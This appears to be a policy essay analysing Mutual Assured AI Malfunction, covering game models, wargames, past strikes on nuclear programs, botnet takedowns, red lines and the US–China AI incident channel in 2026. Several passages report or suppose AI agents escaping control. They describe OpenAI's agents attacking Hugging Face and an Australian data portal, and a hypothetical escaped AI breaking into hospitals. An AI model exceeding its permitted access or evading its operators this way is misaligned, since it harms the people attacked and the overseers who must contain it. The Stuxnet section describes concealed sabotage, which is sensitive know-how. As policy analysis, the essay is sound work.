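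If the rival threatens more than the project itself, unreliable sabotage is enough to deter, as Abecassis expected. But a state that has lost its ports is more likely to hit back hard, which raises K. If the rival puts the cost of the resulting war at 60, it won't carry out the threat, and a racing state that knows this won't be deterred. MAIM can therefore produce mutual restraint if sabotage is very reliable, or if the punishment is severe but not too dangerous to carry out. The critics have shown only that these conditions are hard to meet.

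Raising the stakes makes restraint harder to sustain. If V and L are both 1,000, even the harsher threat has to stop the project 95% of the time to sustain restraint, while the rival becomes willing to sacrifice far more to sabotage it. Both states might then race and sabotage each other in equilibrium, since neither would gain by stopping alone. Mutual sabotage dominates in the game models of *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), but Root adds that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

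Other models reach different conclusions because they assign different values to the outcomes. In a RAND model of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to defect even though both would do better by cooperating, states have reason to accelerate until they have a way to coordinate. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Both conclusions can be right if governments disagree about how likely a race is to end in catastrophe for everyone.

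The two conditions also assume that each side knows when the other is racing and why it was itself attacked. A state that mistakes restraint for racing will sabotage a rival that was doing what the equilibrium required, and the rival will learn that restraint didn't protect it.

### Using threats to win inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja's most ambitious claim is that deterrence could lead to cooperation. They argue that a wary state won't accept a voluntary halt unless it can detect cheating and stop it. The threat of sabotage gives that state a way to stop cheating, as well as leverage to demand inspections. Over time, they hope, inspections could supplement spying and hacking as the basis of deterrence.

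If this happened, it would reduce misreading more than any of their other replies. Inspectors could examine the AI before anyone attacked it, and the target state would know what the acting state had seen. But threats made before the inspections would leave governments more suspicious of each other. Abecassis also notes that states would have to scrutinize coerced information very carefully, since a government that gives in to a threat may still hide what matters most.

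RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rivals that repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, cheat in secret or race openly. Detection deters cheating only while there is time left to punish it, so verification becomes less effective as AGI appears to get closer. But that is about when states would be most eager to demand inspections under MAIM. An agreement would be worth more if they reached it while AGI still seemed far off, but the threat of sabotage would then give them less leverage to secure one.

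RAND's model also requires a government to see what its own AI companies are doing, because otherwise it can't prove it is complying. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A government relying on OpenAI's reports that week could have assured foreign inspectors in good faith that nothing was wrong. Threats of sabotage do little to fix this, since they give companies another reason to keep quiet about their failures.

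### What players have done in exercises

Nobody has tried MAIM on a real superintelligence project, so the closest tests are games. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises about advanced AI, including one based on the scenario *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Work slowed on both sides but continued. He has not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he says his sample is limited.

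These games support the idea of a stable rivalry in which both sides race and sabotage each other, but they are also evidence that a threat alone would not deter either side. They may understate how strongly countries would retaliate against sabotage, because a player who loses three months of simulated training has no voters or generals demanding revenge.

Other players have gone further. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the future of AI that academics have been developing since 2019. Governments that fall behind in the game sometimes resort to military action against the leader. Because the players were not following MAIM, this supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that races are dangerous on their own. But it also suggests that a state losing the race may not stop at the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

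Players' beliefs about AI seem to matter a great deal. In one of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the RAND study that Import AI quoted, and it means two cabinets with the same intelligence reports could make opposite decisions.

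RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that explores when competitors in the AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down. The designers also want to learn how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. They describe their findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, which are too tentative to settle the dispute over MAIM. A useful variation would include a real loss of control in some games and only a rumor of one in others, then compare how often players attacked.

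The Robot Insurgency exercise comes closer to an emergency takedown. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, participants had to recommend a US response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need because the answer would shape how other countries responded. In a real crisis, the first answer could easily be wrong, as Hugging Face's guess about its attackers was in July 2026.

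## What past strikes and cross-border takedowns show

Iraq and Iran have both had to rebuild nuclear facilities after foreign attacks, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American effort against Iran as a precedent for MAIM. For each attack, we can ask what reason the attacker gave, how the target understood it, what the target did next and how long the delay lasted. The same questions apply to police operations against networks of hijacked computers, which are the closest parallel so far to an emergency AI takedown.

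### Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel took responsibility the next day. In the UN Security Council debate on June 12, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, called the raid self-defense, saying that Iraq had been developing the means to obliterate Israel and that diplomacy had failed to stop it (UN Security Council, 1981).

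Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, told the Council that Israel wanted to hide its own nuclear weapons and keep scientific knowledge from the Arabs. He thought Israel's real target was Iraq's leading role among the Arab states. More than ten months earlier, Iraq had warned the Council that Israel's public campaign against the reactor was the prelude to an air strike. Israel's explanation carried little weight in Baghdad because officials there had already dismissed it as propaganda.

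Each side had some evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had visited in January and accounted for all the nuclear material. But Saddam Hussein had said publicly in 1975 that buying the reactors was the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. The reactor was not yet running, so Israel could not point to anything Iraq had done with it. A state that acted against an unfinished AI model would be in the same position. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the Security Council condemned the attack and said that Iraq had a right to redress.

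Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, collects estimates of how much plutonium the Osiraq reactor could have made in a year. The CIA estimated 1 kilogram, the Iraqis about 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken Iraq five years to make at the CIA's rate and less than eight months at Israel's. Israel's higher estimate may be why it attacked the reactor, but a government that already wants to attack also has reason to believe the highest number.

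Hammadi also blamed Israel for two raids on the site in September 1980. Reiter attributes that year's raids to Iran, which was at war with Iraq. Iraq may have misidentified its attacker, or it may have found it more useful to blame Israel.

Historians and political scientists still disagree about whether the 1981 raid delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, has put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter doubts that the raid caused much delay. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and diverting enough plutonium for a single bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods. If the technicians had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

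After the raid, Saddam brought back a leading physicist he had imprisoned and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction while the new program continued out of their sight.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter disputes, holds that the raid worked because it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish before the Gulf War of 1991. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources to conclude that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that hadn't existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

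Her account seems the most convincing, because a program can have more money and a harder job. It also means Israel's success depended partly on luck. Iraq's own chief scientist expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by about 1994, but a war that nobody could have counted on in 1981 stopped him. Reiter adds that unsolved problems with the bomb's design would have kept Iraq from having one by 1991 even without the raid.

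A government that lost its largest data center to an attack might respond as Iraq did and spread its next project over sites too small for satellites to pick out. The attacking state would then know less about the rival's AI than before the attack, including whether anyone had lost control of it.

### Stuxnet and damage that looked like bad luck

The Stuxnet worm attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, connects it to a covert American campaign called Olympic Games. Most analysts hold the United States and Israel responsible, but neither has officially admitted it. The states behind the attack therefore gave no reason for it, and for a while Iran seems not to have known it was under attack.

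Stuxnet took over the equipment that controlled the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes one attack sequence. A centrifuge at Natanz was designed to spin about 1,064 times a second. Stuxnet commanded it to speed up toward 1,410, close to the speed at which the rotor flies apart, and returned it to normal after 15 minutes. About 27 days later, the worm commanded it to slow almost to a stop for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days the cycle repeated. Stuxnet also switched off the alarms that would have warned the operators.

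Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, or about 11.5% of a peak of 8,692, which is close to the figure Abecassis used. This is an estimate of how many broke during those months, and nobody outside Iran knows how many of them Stuxnet broke. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a technical study of the worm, notes that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause.

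The confusion was deliberate. Centrifuges of this type normally broke at a rate of up to 10% a year, or roughly 220 every three months in a plant that size. If all 1,000 broke within three months, the rate was more than four times normal. Iranian engineers could have noticed the increase and still blamed a bad batch of parts, an explanation Albright and colleagues also consider. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analysis estimating that hiding the attack took well over half of the development cost.

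In November 2010, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that Westerners had sent a virus but that his staff had caught it before it did any harm. A few days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had damaged "a limited number" of centrifuges. A target state that plays down the damage avoids public pressure to retaliate, and covert attackers probably rely on this.

The delay was modest. New machines soon replaced the broken ones, according to a Washington Post report summarized by Daily Alert (2011). The report quotes a draft study by the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's organization, which found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the buildup of low-enriched uranium.

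A similar attack on an AI project might achieve even less. If sabotage destroyed 11.5% of a cluster's chips and the developers replaced none, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days, as long as the rest of the cluster kept working. An attack on the cooling could do far more damage but would also be far more obvious.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on June 22. Both said they were trying to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The next day Iran, which describes its program as peaceful, fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and Iranian officials told Al-Monitor (2025) that they intended to keep enriching uranium at home. A simple threshold for retaliation leaves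 out limited responses like the missile attack, which was open but made it easier for Washington to stop.

Officials disagreed almost immediately about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects several of their estimates. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press on an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

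| Who made the estimate | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" before Iran could build nuclear weapons |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Years to rebuild the three sites |
| Pentagon, July 2 | One to two years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Months before Iran could enrich uranium again |
| Early DIA assessment, leaked to the press | A few months |

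The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since a country can resume enriching uranium long before it can build a bomb. But the governments that carried out the strikes gave the longest estimates in public, while the shortest came from a document the Pentagon had not meant to release. A state that justified attacking a data center by how much time the attack had gained would face the same doubts.

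The missing uranium matters more for AI. Iran had threatened to move its enriched uranium if attacked, and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it had moved much of the stockpile before the strikes, according to a New York Times report cited by Just Security. The strikes sealed the entrances to two sites but did not collapse the underground buildings. An AI project's equivalent of the stockpile would be its model weights and training code, which developers can copy to another city in much less time than it takes to load a truck. Bombing a data center would destroy chips that are expensive and slow to replace, but a rival that had copied its weights and code elsewhere would keep most of what it had learned.

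Attacks on Iran did not end there. The United States and Israel struck again in February 2026, in a much wider war.

### Why big programs are harder to stop

Unlike China today, neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The closest historical parallel to an American attack on Chinese AI is the strike on China's nuclear program that Washington considered and rejected in the 1960s. In 1963, an American envoy sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against the program, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather see China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked, unilateral attack. A State Department study had argued that bombing would delay the program by only a few years and that a Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. China tested its first bomb that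 October.

The decision shows that a government can fear a rival's success, have the means to interfere, and still hold back. The advisers judged that they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. An official who thinks superintelligence would permanently end the rivalry would find it harder to reach the same conclusion about a rival's AI program.

In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer proposes that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding isn't worthwhile. A state in the middle may either give up or continue. A state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has invested too much to stop, so an attack may speed up its program. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

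If she is right, the leading AI countries are the worst targets, because their engineers know how to build frontier models and would keep that knowledge after a data center was bombed. She also found that states attacked enemies suspected of seeking the option of a bomb but not those on the threshold of having one. MAIM, by contrast, would have states act when a rival is nearing success. The 2025 strikes on Iran are a partial exception to her finding, since Iran was much closer to a weapon than Iraq had been in 1981.

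### Police operations against botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have secretly infected and can control remotely. Emotet, one of the largest, spread through infected email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines. In January 2021, authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over its servers, with the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinating. They redirected infected computers to servers under police control, and in April a file from the German police removed the malware.

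The authorities announced the operation within days and explained their reasons. No government complained that it was the real target. The operators, or people using their software, had the network running again by November, so the takedown disrupted it for about ten months. That is roughly as long as some estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program from bombing, and the takedown carried far less risk.

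In May 2025, several of the same countries targeted DanaBot and other malicious programs as part of Operation Endgame, a continuing police campaign. Europol reported that the countries had taken down about 300 servers and 650 internet domains and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people. American prosecutors charged 16 people over DanaBot, alleging that a Russia-based group ran it and that one version had been used to spy on military, diplomatic and government computers. Police seized servers in countries that cooperated, and prosecutors charged the suspects in Russia without sending officers there to arrest them. Security researchers found a new version of DanaBot about six months later.

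These operations had several features that strikes on nuclear sites lacked:

- Police usually needed a court order, so someone outside the operation had to look at the evidence first. A saboteur would have trouble getting one without inventing a case. But Beijing would probably not trust an American judge much more than an American general.
- The states that hosted the servers took part, and most of the seizures happened on the territory of a government that had agreed to them.
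- The authorities described what they had done and told people how to check whether their computers had been infected.
- No state lost anything that it would admit to owning.

The last of these probably did the most to keep the peace. Israel also announced its 1981 attack and explained its reasons, but the publicity didn't help. The reactor it bombed was an Iraqi national project, whereas nobody at the UN wanted to defend a gang that robbed bank accounts. An AI system in a major laboratory would be much more like the reactor than the gang, even on the day it escaped.

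Police have also removed malware that belonged to a state. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a program called PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States, using a method developed in France. The department said that hackers paid by the Chinese government had put it there. The FBI had warrants from a federal court and acted only on computers in the country, so it did not have to decide whether it could disable computers in China.

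A government facing an escaped AI could start the same way, by deleting the copies on its own territory and helping its neighbors do the same. It would need nobody's permission. In the hypothetical case of the hospitals, this might stop some of the break-ins and would leave only the original data center in dispute. It could also strengthen a later claim of emergency, because a saboteur trying to delay the rival's program would gain nothing from deleting copies at home. But if the original kept making copies faster than police could delete them, the acting state would again have to decide what to do about the pumps.

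### Data centers as targets in war

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iran was firing drones and missiles at Gulf states at the time, after American and Israeli strikes had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. AWS said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage.

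*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes what were apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to learn how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including the AI model Claude, which it uses for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the attacks affected any of this computing.

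The Bahrain claim is a little odd, since AWS described a drone landing nearby. Iran may have aimed at the building and missed, or Fars may have supplied a motive for a near miss after the fact. Either way, the stated purpose was military, which is neither of the two motives a target state would weigh after an attack on an AI project. In a crisis between great powers, officials who learned of a strike on a data center would also have to consider that a general war was starting and that the enemy was attacking their communications.

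Ownership makes this harder. The buildings were in the UAE and Bahrain, the company was American, and the customers included local banks, so at least three governments had some reason to consider the attack their concern. An emergency takedown at a commercial data center abroad could offend as many governments.

The damage also supports some of MAIM's assumptions about vulnerability. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that an attacker can take a data center offline by knocking out some of its chillers. Operators have mostly used fences and cameras to guard against intruders on the ground. If an ordinary war now leads them to add air defenses, rivals could misread them, as they might misread better cybersecurity.

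### Where the comparison breaks down

When Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in under two minutes, it could be sure that no second Osirak was running elsewhere. A state that bombed one copy of an escaped AI could not be sure that no other copies were running. It might also have only hours to respond, while Osirak would have had to run for months or years before it could threaten anyone.

Botnets are the better comparison in this respect because they spread, but people ran Emotet and DanaBot. The infected computers took orders from whoever held the control servers, so once police had taken over Emotet's servers, they could use them to clean up the infected computers. Copies of an AI that plan for themselves might not depend on a central server. German investigators had also been working on Emotet since 2018, more than two years before the takedown, and an emergency would not allow that much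 time.

Nobody has yet disabled a foreign AI because it had escaped control, so there is no record of how a target state would interpret such an act. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI eventually shut down its own agents, and no foreign government had to decide whether to shut them down itself.

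## Declared red lines, escalation ladders and crisis channels

A government can make a future takedown easier to judge by telling its rivals beforehand what would make it act. Suppose that, a year before the pumps stopped in the hypothetical data center, the neighboring state had publicly promised to disable a foreign AI system only if the system was attacking computers in other countries and its operators had failed to stop it within 24 hours of a request. After the attack on the data center, officials in the target state could check whether it met those conditions. Their records would show whether a request had arrived, and their engineers would know whether they had stopped the AI in time.

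Without such a promise, the acting state can choose afterwards whichever justification best fits the facts. Breaking a promise would also make allies who had relied on it trust the state less. This constrains the state only mildly, since governments have often survived broken promises.

### Separate triggers for an accident and for a bid for dominance

The main trigger for an attack under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the start of an intelligence recursion, which rivals would fear both because it could cause an accident and because it could leave them behind. Other states could not tell from an attack at that point which fear had motivated it. If states declared a separate red line for each danger, an attacker would have to choose which one to invoke. The entries below are illustrations, not any government's policy.

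| | Loss of control | Bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | An AI is attacking systems abroad and its operators can't or won't stop it | A project begins fully autonomous AI research |
| Who can check | The victims and the operators | Mostly the project's own staff |
| What the acting state asks for first | A shutdown of that system | A halt to the research, or inspections |
| What it may disable | Machines running that system | The whole project |
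| When it stops | When the operators can contain the system | When the rival accepts limits |

The last row may matter most to the target state, because the state could rely on better safeguards to prevent a second attack only if it knew that the first was a response to an accident.

Other countries could also endorse the loss-of-control trigger in advance, since an escaped AI would threaten them too. A French or Japanese government might sign a statement about escaped AI systems but refuse to sign one about American or Chinese dominance. If it signed, its view of whether a takedown met the terms would carry more weight than the acting state's.

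A state that promises to act against a rival's AI program only after a loss of control gives up sabotage as a way to avoid being left behind. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the rivalry for good may refuse to make that promise, or may break it. If it instead declares that it will also act to stop the rival from pulling ahead, it keeps the option of sabotage, but the target state will suspect it of using loss of control as a pretext.

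An opportunist could also wait for an accident that satisfies the trigger's wording, but narrow wording makes such an accident much less likely. Suppose the opportunist is willing to wait six months and accidents happen at random times. If the trigger covers any AI that breaks into an outside system, there might be four qualifying accidents a year, a plausible rate given that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed such accidents in 2026. The chance of at least one within six months is then 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. If the wording is so narrow that an accident qualifies only once every five years on average, the chance falls to 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 10%.

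A saboteur might fake an escape by stealing a copy of the model and using it to attack a few hospitals. This is harder if the promise allows a takedown only after the operators have received a request and failed to act, because they can search their own machines and answer that the attacking copy isn't theirs. But a saboteur might send the request to an inbox nobody reads, or set a deadline nobody could meet. The promise should therefore specify the address for requests and how many hours the operators have to act.

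Governments might draft red lines more carefully if they imagined other countries applying the same wording to them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the hacking of an Australian government data portal by OpenAI's agents as an example of agents running out of control. Under a loosely worded red line, Australia could have claimed a right to disable servers in the United States. Washington would presumably want a clause giving operators time to stop the system themselves, and the same clause would protect Chinese companies.

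### How precise a red line has to be

David Abecassis of MIRI wants red lines that a state can communicate clearly and monitor. His example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan. Washington deliberately leaves its response uncertain, but everyone would recognize a large-scale attack on the island. He worries that with AI, the line itself is uncertain. Letting AI write software on its own is acceptable and using it to build a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal is not, but the two may be very close.

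Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can shape a rival's sense of risk through ambiguity and continuing talks as well as precise lines. They compare red lines to legal terms such as "reasonable", which courts apply every day without an exact definition, and they call tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, "particularly fragile". They accept that a line can be too vague, since a rival would learn very little from a threat to act when somebody reaches "AGI". They therefore want states to start with somewhat ambiguous lines and clarify them in talks.

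A vague red line can make a rival more cautious, but it also makes it harder to tell whether an attack was enforcing that line. Suppose a state threatens sabotage if a rival runs 1,000 AI agents on unsupervised research. The rival can run 999 without crossing the line. If it knows only that the line lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with every value equally likely, and it accepts a 10% chance of crossing it, it will stop at 190. But if it runs 500 agents and its data center goes offline, there is a 44% chance that it had crossed the line, and only the attacker knows whether it had.

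In law, an independent court decides what was reasonable, and its rulings guide later cases. A state that attacked to enforce its own vague red line would be interpreting that line itself, after the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja have the better case on deterring a bid for dominance, and Abecassis has the better case on emergencies. A vague red line helps a state deter a rival, because the rival stays well back from it. In an emergency, the operators have already lost control, so the rescuer has no one to deter. The rescuer does need others to be able to check its conduct afterwards, and a vague trigger makes that impossible.

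A precise red line can also be too narrow for a real emergency. A trigger that covers only attacks on foreign computers would leave out an AI that was ordering the ingredients for a pathogen. The state would then have to break its promise to stay within its declared triggers, or do nothing. It could add a clause covering "comparable dangers", but a state that wanted to sabotage a rival's program could use the same clause as a pretext.

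### Sabotage as a message

Mild sabotage would work as the warning that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind only if the rival noticed it, worked out who did it and guessed which line it had crossed. If its pumps stopped, the rival might think that its AI has escaped, that its research has become too autonomous, that its program is too far ahead, or that a wider attack is coming, and it will probably settle on the explanation it already expected.

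An attacker's choice of targets can show what it wanted to stop. Suppose a country has six large clusters, two of which run autonomous research, and hackers stop exactly those two. An attacker choosing two clusters at random would pick that pair only one time in 15, so the country can be fairly confident that the attack was aimed at the research. But autonomous research is both the work most likely to produce a decisive lead and the work most likely to escape control, so the choice fits sabotage and an emergency takedown equally well.

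Sabotage shows resolve because the attacker risks retaliation. Like other costly signals, it shows how much a state cares but not why. The state could send an explanation with the attack, but then the explanation would convey the motive, and the state could have sent it without damaging anything.

A gesture that gave something up would be more informative. A state's hackers could pause a cluster for one minute, damage nothing, and leave a note with their concern and a number to call. Technicians would then look for the way in and close it. A state that planned to sabotage the project later would be reluctant to lose that access, so risking it would be some evidence of good faith. The evidence would be weak if the state had other ways in. An honest state would also lose a tool it might need in a real emergency.

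### The US–China talks of 2026

During Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping discussed AI, and their governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on it. The Chinese foreign ministry called the leaders' exchanges "constructive" (South China Morning Post, 2026).

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the two sides didn't discuss export controls on chips, and Beijing didn't answer at once. Beijing agreed within the week. In a statement carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue as part of their existing trade talks,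 and that they had held the first session.

The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel separately at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews quoted from both announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
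| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |

The White House's claim about the term comes from its fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing's response neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed.

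The disagreement over vocabulary could matter a great deal to a declared red line. The White House uses "super intelligence" for any AI, including a chatbot. *Superintelligence Strategy* and most other writing on the subject use it to mean a system vastly better than humans. If an American official warned that the United States would not tolerate a Chinese "SI" project, a Chinese official might not know whether the warning covered a future machine or every AI company in China.

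Bessent said future US-China talks could address protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he described the channel as a direct line that each country could use to quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, the Azerbaijani agency Report.az reported.

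Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this in writing after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In its own account, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems (Czech portal Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, "An algorithm must not decide over life and death").

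If both countries keep to what Bessent described, neither could leave a major takedown to software that strikes back automatically. But they haven't said whether hacking a data center's pumps counts as a major military operation.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official in Beijing who later received an emergency notice from the Treasury might remember that remark. The Treasury had also just helped write new restrictions on China's access to chips, according to Bloomberg's report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

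The governments set the next session of the dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the channel could carry

Bessent described a channel that a country would use to report on its own models. In the hypothetical case, the target state would use it to tell its neighbor that an AI had escaped from the data center. But a government can report only what its companies know and tell it. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

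A government would also hesitate to tell a rival about an escape if the rival had promised to disable escaped AI systems, because the report would help show that the condition for a takedown had been met. The rival could reduce this fear by promising to wait, say, 48 hours after any voluntary report before acting, as long as the operators kept sharing their progress.

An emergency takedown also needs messages in the other direction. The neighboring state would want to report that an AI in the data center was attacking its hospitals and ask the operators to shut it down. Asking first would also be a sign of good faith, since a saboteur wouldn't want to alert the operators. Neither government has said whether one side can use the channel to raise an incident involving the other's models.

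The victims may not know whose model it is. Hugging Face didn't until it and OpenAI compared stolen credentials. Governments could make the same comparison without revealing the credentials by running each one through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that nobody can practically reverse, and exchanging only the codes. Matching codes would show that both governments had found the same stolen credentials.

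Hashes could also make evidence more believable after an attack. A state that had decided to stop the pumps could send the hash of its evidence an hour beforehand and release the evidence later. The target state could then recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had written or altered the file after the attack. This would answer the suspicion that officials had built a case to fit a decision already made, but it wouldn't prove that the file was accurate.

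The public terms cover very little of this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither side has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In a Straits Times article, investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" includes a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash. Researcher Christopher LaRoche says in the same article that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that agents found in its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

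### When nobody answers

Washington and Moscow set up the best-known hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were heading there only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. A state carrying out a takedown would also need to explain a move that the other side might easily misread. But Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could watch what Johnson's aircraft did, and a rival would have no similar way to check the state's explanation.

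The lines between the American and Chinese militaries have a worse record. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Indo-Pacific coordinator, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the couple of times Americans had tried it. Beijing suspended the line in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen the line, but they made only limited use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defense officials met on November 2 and 3, 2026, to discuss crisis communication again.

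In 2022 and 2023, Beijing stopped answering Washington in protest at American actions, including a visit to Taiwan. A takedown of a Chinese AI system would be a much greater offense, so an American explanation sent after the attack might go unanswered when it mattered most. A warning sent before the attack is more likely to get a response. Technical staff who exchange reports of minor incidents every week may also be more likely to answer than an official whose phone line is reserved for emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking. The AI dialogue could help to form one, but it is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs might interrupt it.

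How long a rescuer should wait for an answer depends partly on how often anyone replies. Let *h* be the harm the AI does each hour, *W* the hours spent waiting, *C* the cost of a hostile takedown, including any retaliation, and *r* the chance that the operators receive the request and shut the system down. Waiting costs *Wh* and saves *C* with probability *r*, so asking first is worthwhile if

*Wh* < *rC*.

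Suppose *h* is 1, *C* is 50, and operators who receive a request comply half the time. If the request always gets through, *r* is 0.5 and the state should be willing to wait up to 25 hours. If only one request in five gets through, *r* falls to 0.1 and the limit is 5 hours.

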